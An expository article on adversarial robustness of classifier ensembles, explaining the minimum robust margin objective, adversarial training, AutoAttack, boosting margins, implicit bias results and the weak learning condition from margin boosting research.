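# The minimum robust margin as a training objective for adversarially robust ensembles

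## Adversarial inputs, ensembles and margins

An ensemble is a classifier made up of several models that vote on each input. An adversarial input is an ordinary input, typically a photograph, that somebody has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers who work on robust ensembles study how to choose the models and weight their votes so that such alterations don't change the outcome. One approach is to train the ensemble to maximize the minimum robust margin, which is the smallest lead that the true class keeps over its closest rival across all training examples and all alterations open to the attacker. This approach combines two older lines of work, adversarial training and boosting, and most of its vocabulary comes from them.

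### The attacker's budget

A digital image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255 (or between 0 and 1 after rescaling). An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Its size has to be limited for any defence to be possible. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can change every value by more than half its range can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what the original showed.

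Researchers fix the set of allowed perturbations in advance, usually as an epsilon-ball, which contains all perturbations whose size in a chosen norm is at most epsilon. For images, the most common norm is l-infinity, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value. With epsilon at 8/255, each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. This is a small change to any one value, but the attacker may change every value at once, and an image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values.

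Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right under every perturbation in the ball. Because they can't try every perturbation, experimenters report accuracy under the attack they ran. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make a loss L small on the training data. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the problem:

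$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its true class, and B(ε) the epsilon-ball. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The minimisation outside is the training, which changes the parameters to make this worst-case loss small. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, replaces every image with its perturbed version, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies that step for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss does go down.

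Adversarial training makes networks usefully robust, but their accuracy under attack is still rather poor. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 45.8% under the hardest attack tested at epsilon 8/255. Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task ended up predicting the same class for every input when trained adversarially. This is one reason for interest in ensembles, since voting combines smaller classifiers into a larger one.

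### PGD and AutoAttack

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used, both in training and in testing, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball around the image. It then computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips anything that has strayed outside the ball back to its edge. Then it repeats:

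$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

where Π is the clipping. (The loss goes up, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.)

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two, the fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a network gives to the true class. If the probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

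Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its step when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs the network's scores but no gradients.

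The mixture of attacks is useful because a network can resist one attack and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network in the tests kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD but had 0% against the version aimed at specific classes. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks without random components, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The drop was comparatively small for a network from Mądry and colleagues, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

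AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. When *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed the AutoAttack accuracy of more than 120 defences. The experiments in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still rely on it. But Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that a proper test needs an attack built for the particular defence, and that building one cannot be automated.

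### Weighted votes and boosting

In a weighted vote, each base classifier names one class for the input. A set of ensemble weights Q, none negative and all together summing to one, fixes how much each vote counts. The ensemble's score for a class is the total weight of the base classifiers that named it, and the class with the highest score wins. (When the base classifiers are neural networks, which produce a score for every class, the ensemble can add up weighted scores instead of votes.)

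Boosting builds such an ensemble one member at a time. It begins with equal weight on every training case and fits a base classifier. It then raises the weight of the cases that this classifier got wrong, fits the next classifier to the reweighted data, and repeats. These case weights are used only during fitting. A separate set of weights, on the classifiers, makes up Q and stays in the finished ensemble. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, was the first practical boosting algorithm. It is appealing because, with two classes, each base classifier need only do slightly better than a coin toss on whatever weighting of the cases it receives.

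AdaBoost also puzzled people because its test error could keep falling after its training error reached zero. In a letter recognition experiment in *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998), a single decision tree misclassified 13.8% of the test cases. Five boosted trees made no errors on the training data and misclassified 8.4% of the test cases. A thousand trees misclassified only 3.1%, though one might have expected the extra trees to be useless or harmful. Schapire and colleagues argued that the extra trees improved the margin, which training error doesn't measure.

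### The margin of a vote

The margin at an input is the ensemble's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. Writing $[h_Q(x)]_j$ for the score that the ensemble with weights Q gives to class j,

$$\mathrm{mg}(Q,x,y) = [h_Q(x)]_y - \max_{y' \neq y}\,[h_Q(x)]_{y'}$$

Suppose ten base classifiers, each with weight 0.1, classify a picture of a cat into one of three classes. Six vote for cat, three for dog and one for horse. The scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If a perturbation moves two of the cat votes to dog, the scores become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the margin is −0.1, and the ensemble is wrong. If one of those two votes had gone to horse instead, cat and dog would have tied at 0.4 and the margin would be zero. The margin depends only on the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so an attacker does best to move all the votes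 it changes to the same wrong class.

The margin measures the true class's lead in votes. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the true class wins outright. It differs from the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the ensemble classifies differently. A large value of one does not guarantee a large value of the other.

In the letter experiment, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds. After a hundred rounds none did, although the training error was zero throughout. Schapire and colleagues also proved a bound on test error that is lower when fewer training examples have small margins.

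It is a short step from there to an objective. The minimum margin of an ensemble is its smallest margin over the training set S, and margin boosting looks for the weights that make it largest:

$$\max_{Q}\; \min_{(x,y)\in S}\; \mathrm{mg}(Q,x,y)$$

If the result is positive, the ensemble classifies every training example correctly, with at least that much of a lead on each.

Accounts of AdaBoost often present it as a method for solving this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, write that AdaBoost.MR, a multi-class version, "can be viewed as solving" it. That is too generous, at least for AdaBoost in its basic two-class form. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2007), in *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function*, set out what holds there. If the largest attainable minimum margin is some ρ above zero, AdaBoost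 ends up with at least

$$\Upsilon(\rho) = \frac{-\ln(1-\rho^2)}{\ln\big((1+\rho)/(1-\rho)\big)}$$

which is always more than ρ/2. Earlier work had established that floor; Rudin and colleagues proved that AdaBoost can land arbitrarily close to it. For ρ = 0.5 the formula gives about 0.26, so in a bad case AdaBoost leaves nearly half of the available margin on the table.

Other algorithms do maximise the minimum margin, including Leo Breiman's arc-gv and two by Rudin and colleagues with proven rates of convergence. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, showed that AdaBoost approximately does so too if each of its steps is scaled down by a small constant. Without that change, AdaBoost tends to produce large margins but is not guaranteed to maximise the smallest one. The exact maximum may not be worth pursuing, since according to *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*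 (2025), methods that consider only the smallest margin often classify poorly.

### Ensembles against an attacker

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single network often lacks the power to withstand every perturbation an attacker can make. A vote among several networks might be more robust, because a perturbation that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Boosting can also build the ensemble from networks that are each only weakly robust. In *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) suggest producing these by training small networks briefly, with each new one concentrating on the examples where its predecessors were vulnerable.

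All of this depends on the members failing on different inputs, and by default they don't. Adversarial examples tend to transfer, so a perturbation computed against one network often fools another trained separately. Some researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement among the members' predictions. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Pang and colleagues proposed one such defence because networks trained for diversity might share fewer weaknesses.

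These defences have a poor record. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of weak defences against an attacker who knows how the defence works, and defeated all three. When they stacked three detectors of adversarial inputs, fooling all the detectors took barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. The combinations they studied were mostly meant to flag altered inputs, so the result bears only indirectly on ensembles that vote on the right class. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences of various kinds, three of them ensembles, including the diversity defence of Pang and colleagues. For nearly all thirteen, the inventors had reported tests against attacks they believed were tailored to the defence, but these tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues add that the underlying ideas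 may still have merit.

The pattern has continued with a more recent defence, which combines a network's intermediate representations at several image resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks that reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at epsilon 8/255. The 11% comes from a corrected version of the evaluation. The first version reported robustness near zero because it used perturbations far outside the permitted ball, an error described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025).

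Most of these ensembles were designed on the hunch that variety would help. Boosting has a firmer basis, because it states an objective and the conditions under which an algorithm can reach it, and a few researchers had begun to apply it to the adversarial setting. Andriushchenko and Hein did this in 2019 for decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, and Abernethy and colleagues introduced a framework for many classes in 2021. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on margin boosting at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, circumvented another ensemble defence, by Pinot and colleagues, and proposed a robust version of the margin objective, which is to maximise the smallest margin over all training examples and all perturbations in the epsilon-ball.

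## Stating the objective: margins at perturbed inputs

An ensemble can have a large minimum margin and no robustness at all, because the minimum margin takes in only the training examples as they stand. Zhang and colleagues therefore extend the minimum to everything the attacker can make of those examples:

$$\mathrm{mg}_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q,S)=\min_{(x,y)\in S}\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)}\;\mathrm{mg}(Q,x+\delta,y)$$

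The inner minimum is the true class's smallest lead (or largest deficit) over all attacks on one training example. The outer minimum is the lowest of these values across the training examples. Zhang and colleagues treat the maximisation over Q as a game between a learner, who picks the weights, and an attacker, who picks the example, the perturbation and the wrong class.

When epsilon is zero, the minimum robust margin equals the ordinary minimum margin. As epsilon grows, the attacker can still use every earlier perturbation as well as new ones, so the minimum robust margin can only stay the same or fall.

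The minimum robust margin is positive exactly when the ensemble has 100% robust accuracy on the training set. If it is positive, the true class leads at every perturbed version of every example, so the ensemble classifies them all correctly. Conversely, if the ensemble classifies them all correctly, every margin is positive. A finite set of voters can produce only finitely many different margins, so the smallest is positive too. With infinitely many voters, the margins could get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The equivalence requires counting a tie as an error, which is reasonable because Zhang and colleagues break ties at random, so a tied ensemble would sometimes be wrong.

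When the minimum robust margin is positive, its size also matters. Moving a vote from the true class to its closest rival lowers the margin by twice that vote's weight. An ensemble with a minimum robust margin of 0.3 therefore stays correct on every training example, under every allowed perturbation, even if members with just under 0.15 of the total weight change their votes. A negative minimum is much less informative, because an ensemble that fails on one example in a thousand can have the same minimum, say −0.2, as one that fails on half of them.

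### An example with six voters

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, three training examples and six numerical features. Each of six base classifiers reads one feature and votes +1 if that feature is above zero and −1 otherwise.

Three of the features are faint, with size 0.05. Their sign matches the true class on all three examples, so the classifiers that use them make no mistakes. The other three features are strong, with size 0.5, but each has the wrong sign on a different example, so the classifier that uses it gets one of the three examples wrong.

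The attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.1. This can turn a faint feature from 0.05 to −0.05, making all the faint-feature classifiers vote wrongly at once. A strong feature moves from 0.5 to 0.4 at worst, so no strong-feature classifier changes its vote. With or without the attacker, an equal vote of the strong-feature classifiers has two right and one wrong on every example, so its margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

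If the faint-feature group has total weight a and the strong-feature group has the rest, with equal shares inside each group, the minimum margin is 1/3 + 2a/3 and the minimum robust margin is 1/3 − 4a/3:

| Weight on faint-feature classifiers | Minimum margin | Minimum robust margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Maximising the minimum margin puts all the weight on the faint features and gives an ensemble with 0% robust accuracy, whereas maximising the minimum robust margin puts no weight on them.

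Unequal weights can't raise the smallest margin under attack above 1/3. Each strong-feature classifier is right on two of the three inputs and wrong on one, so it adds its weight once to the sum of the three margins. Each faint-feature classifier is wrong on all three, so it subtracts three times its weight. Since the weights sum to 1, the three margins add up to at most 1, and the smallest is at most 1/3.

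### Linear scores

For votes, finding the worst perturbation generally takes a search. For a linear score there is a formula. Let the classifier compute w·x, with a weight for each input value, and predict +1 or −1 by its sign. With y as the true class, the margin is y(w·x), and a perturbation δ changes it by y(w·δ). The most that an attacker can subtract is epsilon times the dual norm of w, which is by definition the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations of size 1. So

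$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=y\,(w\cdot x)-\epsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

Against an l-infinity attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w, because the attacker can move every input value by epsilon in whichever direction lowers the margin. Against an attacker limited in Euclidean length (the l2 norm), the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w.

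The difference is large for images. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 each, an attacker can lower the score by 0.96 at epsilon 8/255 in l-infinity. If the weight vector had the same Euclidean length but only one nonzero weight, the attacker could lower it by only 0.017.

The formula also shows when the robust objective is redundant. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits an older result from robust optimisation that maximising a linear classifier's margin at a fixed dual norm also maximises its input margin, because y(w·x) divided by the dual norm of w is the distance from x to the decision boundary. When the dual norm is fixed at 1, the attacker subtracts exactly epsilon from every margin of every classifier, so the ranking of classifiers doesn't change and the ordinary and robust objectives have the same solution.

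This happens even with the six features above. If we replace the votes with the feature values and make the absolute weights add up to 1, the faint features give a minimum margin of 0.05 and the strong ones 1/6. Subtracting 0.1 turns these into −0.05 and about 0.07, so the strong features have the larger minimum margin both before and after the subtraction. Voting caused the conflict in the earlier example because it keeps only the sign of each feature and discards its size.

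The objectives can also rank classifiers differently for linear scores if something other than the dual norm fixes the scale of w. For example, if w has Euclidean length 1 and the attacker is l-infinity bounded, the amount subtracted from the margin varies between classifiers.

### Lipschitz bounds

Most networks have no such formula, but a weaker statement holds for any score that can't change too fast. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L times r. If every class score has constant L, the difference between two scores has constant at most 2L, and so

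$$\mathrm{mg}_{\mathrm{rob}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{mg}-2L\epsilon$$

where the right-hand side uses the minimum margin at the unperturbed examples. A large enough margin at a point thus guarantees a positive margin around it. For a linear score, y(w·x) has the dual norm of w as its Lipschitz constant and the bound is exact. For a network, it can be very loose, because L has to cover the steepest place anywhere while the ball around an example may be fairly flat.

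Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten, but changes no decision. A margin therefore measures robustness only relative to L. A vote has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at its threshold, which is how the margin in the example could go from 1 to −1.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a bound of this sort on each neuron to construct a robust network. Their training examples have d values and Euclidean length √d, and no two examples point in nearly the same direction. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each training example has its own neuron, whose input is 1 at that example and −1 or lower at every other example, where the neuron is therefore off. In the best case, when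 the examples are perpendicular, the weights are small enough that a perturbation of length √d/4 changes each neuron's input by at most 1/2, so the example's own neuron stays on, the others stay off, and the classification does not change.

### What gradient training does without an attacker

Ordinary training increases a margin, so it might be expected to find a robust network if one exists. With the exponential loss, each example contributes e raised to minus its margin. If the two smallest margins are 1 and 2, the first example contributes about three times as much loss as the second. If the network multiplies its scores by twenty, the margins become 20 and 40, and the first example contributes about 500 million times as much. Once a network has fitted its data and its scores keep growing, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the example with the smallest margin, so reducing the loss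 amounts to raising that margin.

Lyu and Li made this precise in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), and Ji and Telgarsky completed the result a year later. It concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α, and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss ever falls low enough that every training example is right, the parameters grow without limit and their direction settles on a stationary point of

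$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1\ \text{for every } i$$

Finding the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to maximizing the minimum margin at a fixed parameter size. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) but may not be even a local optimum.

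The constraints apply only at the training points, and the norm measures parameters, not sensitivity to the input. Vardi and colleagues proved that in the setting of their robust network, if the examples are also few and nearly perpendicular, every stationary point for a ReLU network with one hidden layer is fragile. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for the negative examples, flips the network's classification of every training example. It lies along the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, and its length is of order √(d/m) for m examples when each class has a fixed share of them. After the perturbation, a margin that training had raised to 1 is −1 or lower.

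A fragile network can have a larger margin relative to parameter size than a robust one. Suppose there are 2,500 perpendicular examples, half in each class, each with 10,000 input values and length 100. A network with just two neurons can fit them if one neuron's weights are proportional to the sum of the positive examples and the other's to the sum of the negative ones. Both neurons respond to a whole class, so the effect of a small step along the combined direction adds up across all the examples, and a perturbation of length 4 is enough to turn a score of 1 into −1. The network with a neuron for each example withstands any perturbation up to length 25. But its squared parameter norm is about 5,000, against 2.25 for the two-neuron network, so the two-neuron network's margin relative to parameter size is more than 2,000 times larger.

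The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, Euclidean perturbations and robustness on the training data. Its limit on the number of examples keeps the data set smaller than the input dimension. Vardi and colleagues extend it to larger data sets in which only a limited number of examples sit exactly at the margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation also flipped the predicted label of almost every example when the data set was much larger than the input dimension.

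Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two of the restrictions. Their data come from clusters, the training set can be large, and the result concerns unseen examples. With high probability, gradient flow finds a network that classifies new inputs well but can be fooled by a perturbation much shorter than √d, although networks exist that withstand perturbations of order √d. The result still assumes one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular cluster centres. The activation function also matters. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness* reports that shallow networks with a generalised ReLU were much more robust on real data than those with standard ReLU.

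Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might improve robustness because it increases the margin. A larger margin at a given parameter size can improve the Lipschitz guarantee for one network during training, but that network can still end up far less robust than another that fits the same data. The theory therefore gives a good reason to include the perturbations explicitly in the objective rather than rely on large margins at the training points.

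### What gradient training does with an attacker

Adversarial training does put the perturbations in, though it minimises an average loss and not the minimum robust margin. For linear classifiers, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that it reaches the minimum robust margin anyway. With the exponential loss and exact attacks in most of the usual norms, including l-infinity, the direction of the weights converges to the solution of

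$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; y_i\,\big(w\cdot(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

This is the minimum robust margin objective for a linear score of fixed Euclidean length.

The result requires epsilon to be smaller than the largest input margin that any linear classifier attains on the data, measured in the attacker's norm. Otherwise, no linear classifier has a positive minimum robust margin. If epsilon is larger, adversarial training has a finite solution, the same one that ordinary training would reach with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. This solution balances losses across the examples instead of maximising the smallest margin.

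Against a Euclidean attacker, ordinary and adversarial training converge to the same classifier, as the linear formula implies, but adversarial training can get there much faster. To come within a distance η of the limiting direction, ordinary gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in 1/η, while adversarial training needs a number proportional to 1/η², up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues obtain this speedup by setting epsilon just below the largest attainable margin, which is unknown before training, and the gap between the two has to shrink as the planned number of steps grows.

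Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found a similar speed-up for a fixed epsilon and showed that it depends on the gradient steps. They also considered a learner that collects adversarial examples and, at each round, picks any linear classifier that is correct on everything collected so far. Even with only two training points, this learner can keep picking classifiers with tiny margins for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension, because there are so many directions in which to find new adversarial examples.

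Less has been proved for networks. Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for deep linear networks on linearly separable data, adversarial training leads to the max-margin solution of the original data. For non-linear homogeneous networks, they connect adversarial training to a margin problem whose constraints apply at the adversarial examples. A network like the two-neuron one above could not meet such constraints against the worst perturbations once epsilon reached 2, because a perturbation of that length brings its score down to zero, and scaling up the parameters doesn't change that. The solution is again only a stationary point of the margin problem, and the adversarial examples are those that a particular attack produces, which may not be the worst in the ball.

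Researchers later studied optimisers other than gradient descent, mostly for training without an attacker. Faghri and colleagues showed that, in linear models, the optimiser determines which type of attack the classifier ends up most robust to. Gradient descent gives the greatest robustness to Euclidean perturbations; coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, to l-infinity perturbations; and sign gradient descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient, to perturbations limited in total absolute change.

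*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the stationary-point result to this whole family of methods for homogeneous networks, with each method's margin measured in its own norm. ReLU networks qualify if they have no bias terms or skip connections. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) added these two widely used optimisers. Its results assume a decaying learning rate, a smooth activation function (which rules out ordinary ReLU), and parameters that converge in direction. The optimiser and attack match in the linear case because the weights multiply the input directly, whereas in a deep network these norms measure the parameters.

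### The size of epsilon and the worst example

The minimum robust margin depends on the choice of epsilon, the largest perturbation allowed. If epsilon is too small, the ensemble has no protection against slightly larger changes, and if it is too large, the objective becomes useless. Suppose that two training examples with different labels are so close that one input lies in both of their epsilon-balls. At that input, any lead of the first class over the second is an equal deficit for the second, so the two margins add up to at most zero. No ensemble can then have a positive minimum robust margin, so an ensemble that ignores its input and splits its vote equally among all the classes is optimal, with a margin of zero.

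Faghri and colleagues favour a definition from robust optimisation that avoids the choice. Under this definition, the best classifier is the one that stays right on all the training data up to the largest possible epsilon. The classifier must therefore fit the data perfectly, which large networks can usually do. The definition also ignores the size of the lead. In the six-voter example, every ensemble in the table with less than 1/4 of its weight on the faint features withstands shifts of just under 0.5, so the definition ranks them all equally. The minimum robust margin is largest for the ensemble with no weight on those features.

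The other difficulty is that the objective depends entirely on the worst example. If a fourth example is added to the six-voter problem, a copy of the first with the wrong label, every ensemble's margins on the two copies add up to at most zero, so the best attainable value drops from 1/3 to zero. One way to reach zero is to give weight 1/2 to the strong-feature classifier that was wrong on the first example and 1/4 to each of the other two. The ensemble then ties on the first example, which it got right with a margin of 1/3 before the mislabeled copy was added. Its lead on the other two examples no longer affects the objective.

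A network cannot robustly fit both a mislabelled example and a neighbour within twice epsilon that carries the correct label, even if the two inputs are not identical. Where a network could in principle fit the wrong labels, fitting them robustly is still harder. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), a network needs a significantly more complicated decision boundary to memorise adversarial examples with random labels.

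Averaging the loss, as adversarial training does, reduces the influence of any single example, but the average can hide a failure. Faghri and colleagues describe this trade-off for models that cannot drive the loss to zero. Suppose one model gets all 100 examples right under attack, each with a margin of 0.1. Its total exponential loss is about 90. Another has margins of 3 on 99 examples and −4.4 on the last, which it gets wrong. Its total loss is about 86, so minimizing the average loss selects the second model. Maximizing the minimum robust margin selects the first, which is the better choice if the last label is correct and probably the worse one if it isn't.

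## Checking that the base classifiers are strong enough

The base classifiers limit how large the minimum robust margin can get, so it helps to know before training for this objective whether a positive value is possible. Zhang and colleagues give a condition on the base classifiers that holds exactly when it is. They derive the condition from the zero-sum game between learner and attacker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

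### The game

A case is one choice by the attacker: a training example (x, y), a perturbation δ, and a wrong class y′ to push the vote towards. When a single base classifier h meets a single case, the learner receives

$$u(h;x,y,y',\delta)=\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=y]-\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=y']$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The payoff is 1 if h names the true class, −1 if it names y′, and 0 if it names some other class.

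The payoff, averaged over the ensemble weights, is the score of the true class minus the score of y′. The attacker's best choice is the highest-scoring wrong class, which reduces the payoff to the margin, together with the example and perturbation where the margin is smallest. So the learner's problem is the one from the previous section, with an attacker who moves second.

The attacker may also choose at random, from a distribution P over cases. The objective becomes

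$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y',\delta)\sim P}\;u(h;x,y,y',\delta)$$

and its value stays the same, because an average over cases is never lower than the lowest of them. Randomising does help an attacker who has to move first. In the six-voter example, an attacker who commits to one training example loses outright, since two of the strong-feature classifiers are right on it. If the attacker instead spreads the probability evenly over the three examples and flips all the faint features, no classifier averages more than 1/3, which is also what the learner can guarantee when moving first. The order of play makes no difference here.

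### Swapping the order of play

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the learner's guaranteed payoff when moving first is at most the payoff when moving second. A minimax theorem states conditions under which the two payoffs are equal. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) starts from John von Neumann's original theorem, which covers players who each mix a finite number of options. That is enough for the six voters, but it doesn't directly cover a class of neural networks with continuous parameters or an epsilon-ball with infinitely many perturbations.

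Zhang and colleagues assume that the set of base classifiers and the set of perturbations are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded), and use Sion's generalisation of the minimax theorem. But Sion also requires the payoff to be semicontinuous, which means roughly that if a player's choices approach a limit, the limit must be at least as good for that player as the choices leading up to it. Votes jump from one class to another, so a payoff based on them can violate this requirement.

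The payoff can depend heavily on who moves first, as the following example shows. There is one training example, at 0, and the attacker may shift it by up to 1. Each base classifier is labeled by a number θ from 0 to 1. A classifier with θ above zero errs only on inputs strictly between 0 and θ, and the classifier with θ = 0 errs everywhere. The set of shifts and the set of θ values are both compact. If the attacker moves first, the learner can pick a positive θ so small that the attacker's shift almost never falls between 0 and θ, and the payoff is close to its maximum of 1. If the learner moves first, the attacker can pick a positive shift so small that nearly all the ensemble weight is on classifiers that err there, and the payoff is close to its minimum of −1.

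The published proof therefore has a gap, but a convention for ties closes it. When a network's top scores tie, we count an error if the true class is among them, and we count the network as voting for every wrong class in the tie. If the scores vary continuously with the input, the payoff is then semicontinuous on the attacker's side. That is enough for Kneser's 1952 version of the minimax theorem, which requires no further condition on the learner's side. In the example above, every classifier would now err at 0, and the attacker would win by leaving the input unchanged, whichever side moved first.

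The difficulty does not arise on a computer. A digital image has finitely many altered versions, and parameters stored with finite precision give finitely many networks, so von Neumann's minimax theorem is enough.

### The weak learning condition

Zhang and colleagues require that for every distribution P over cases, some base classifier h satisfies

$$\Pr_{P}[h(x+\delta)=y]\;\ge\;\Pr_{P}[h(x+\delta)=y']+\tau$$

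with the same τ > 0 for every P. A classifier that guesses at random names y and y′ equally often, so τ is the required edge over guessing. With two classes, the condition amounts to an accuracy of at least (1 + τ)/2. With ten classes, a classifier can meet it while being wrong most of the time. For example, if it names the true class in 15% of cases and y′ in 10%, its edge is 0.05.

A base classifier doesn't have to be robust by itself. The learner chooses h after the distribution P over perturbed inputs is fixed, so h only has to classify inputs from P well enough, and a different classifier may do so for the next distribution.

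The paper's central result (Lemma 6 and Theorem 1) is that this condition holds exactly when some weighted vote of the base classifiers has 100% robust accuracy on the training set. In that case, every vote that maximises the minimum robust margin also has 100% robust accuracy.

To prove it, suppose first that such a vote exists, with weights Q. Its minimum robust margin is some τ > 0, so its payoff is at least τ in every case, and so is its average payoff under any P. This payoff is the Q-weighted average of the members' payoffs, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one member has a payoff of at least τ under P, as the condition requires. This half of the proof doesn't need a minimax theorem.

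Now suppose the condition holds. An attacker who moves first always concedes at least τ:

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\,u\;\ge\;\tau$$

Allowing the learner to mix classifiers changes nothing on the left, again because no average beats the best member. The minimax theorem then swaps the order:

$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\,u\;\ge\;\tau$$

An attacker who knows Q can do no better than choose a single case, so the left side is the largest attainable minimum robust margin. Because this margin is positive, an ensemble that attains it has 100% robust accuracy on the training set.

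The proof also shows that the largest edge the base classifiers can guarantee equals the largest minimum robust margin a vote can reach. For the six voters, both are 1/3.

The condition is most useful for showing that the base classifiers are too weak, because it fails if there is even one distribution on which none of them has an edge. In the previous section's example, the attacker can put half the probability on the original and half on its mislabelled copy, and then no base classifier has an edge, however large or well trained it is.

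### How far the optimality claim goes

Zhang and colleagues also claim that margin boosting is optimal: no other boosting framework can guarantee 100% robust accuracy under a milder condition on the base classifiers. Their proof is that any condition guaranteeing this accuracy implies that some vote of the base classifiers achieves it, and if such a vote exists, the weak learning condition holds, so no sufficient condition can be milder. When epsilon is zero, this gives a result that Mukherjee and Schapire obtained in 2013 for ordinary multi-class boosting.

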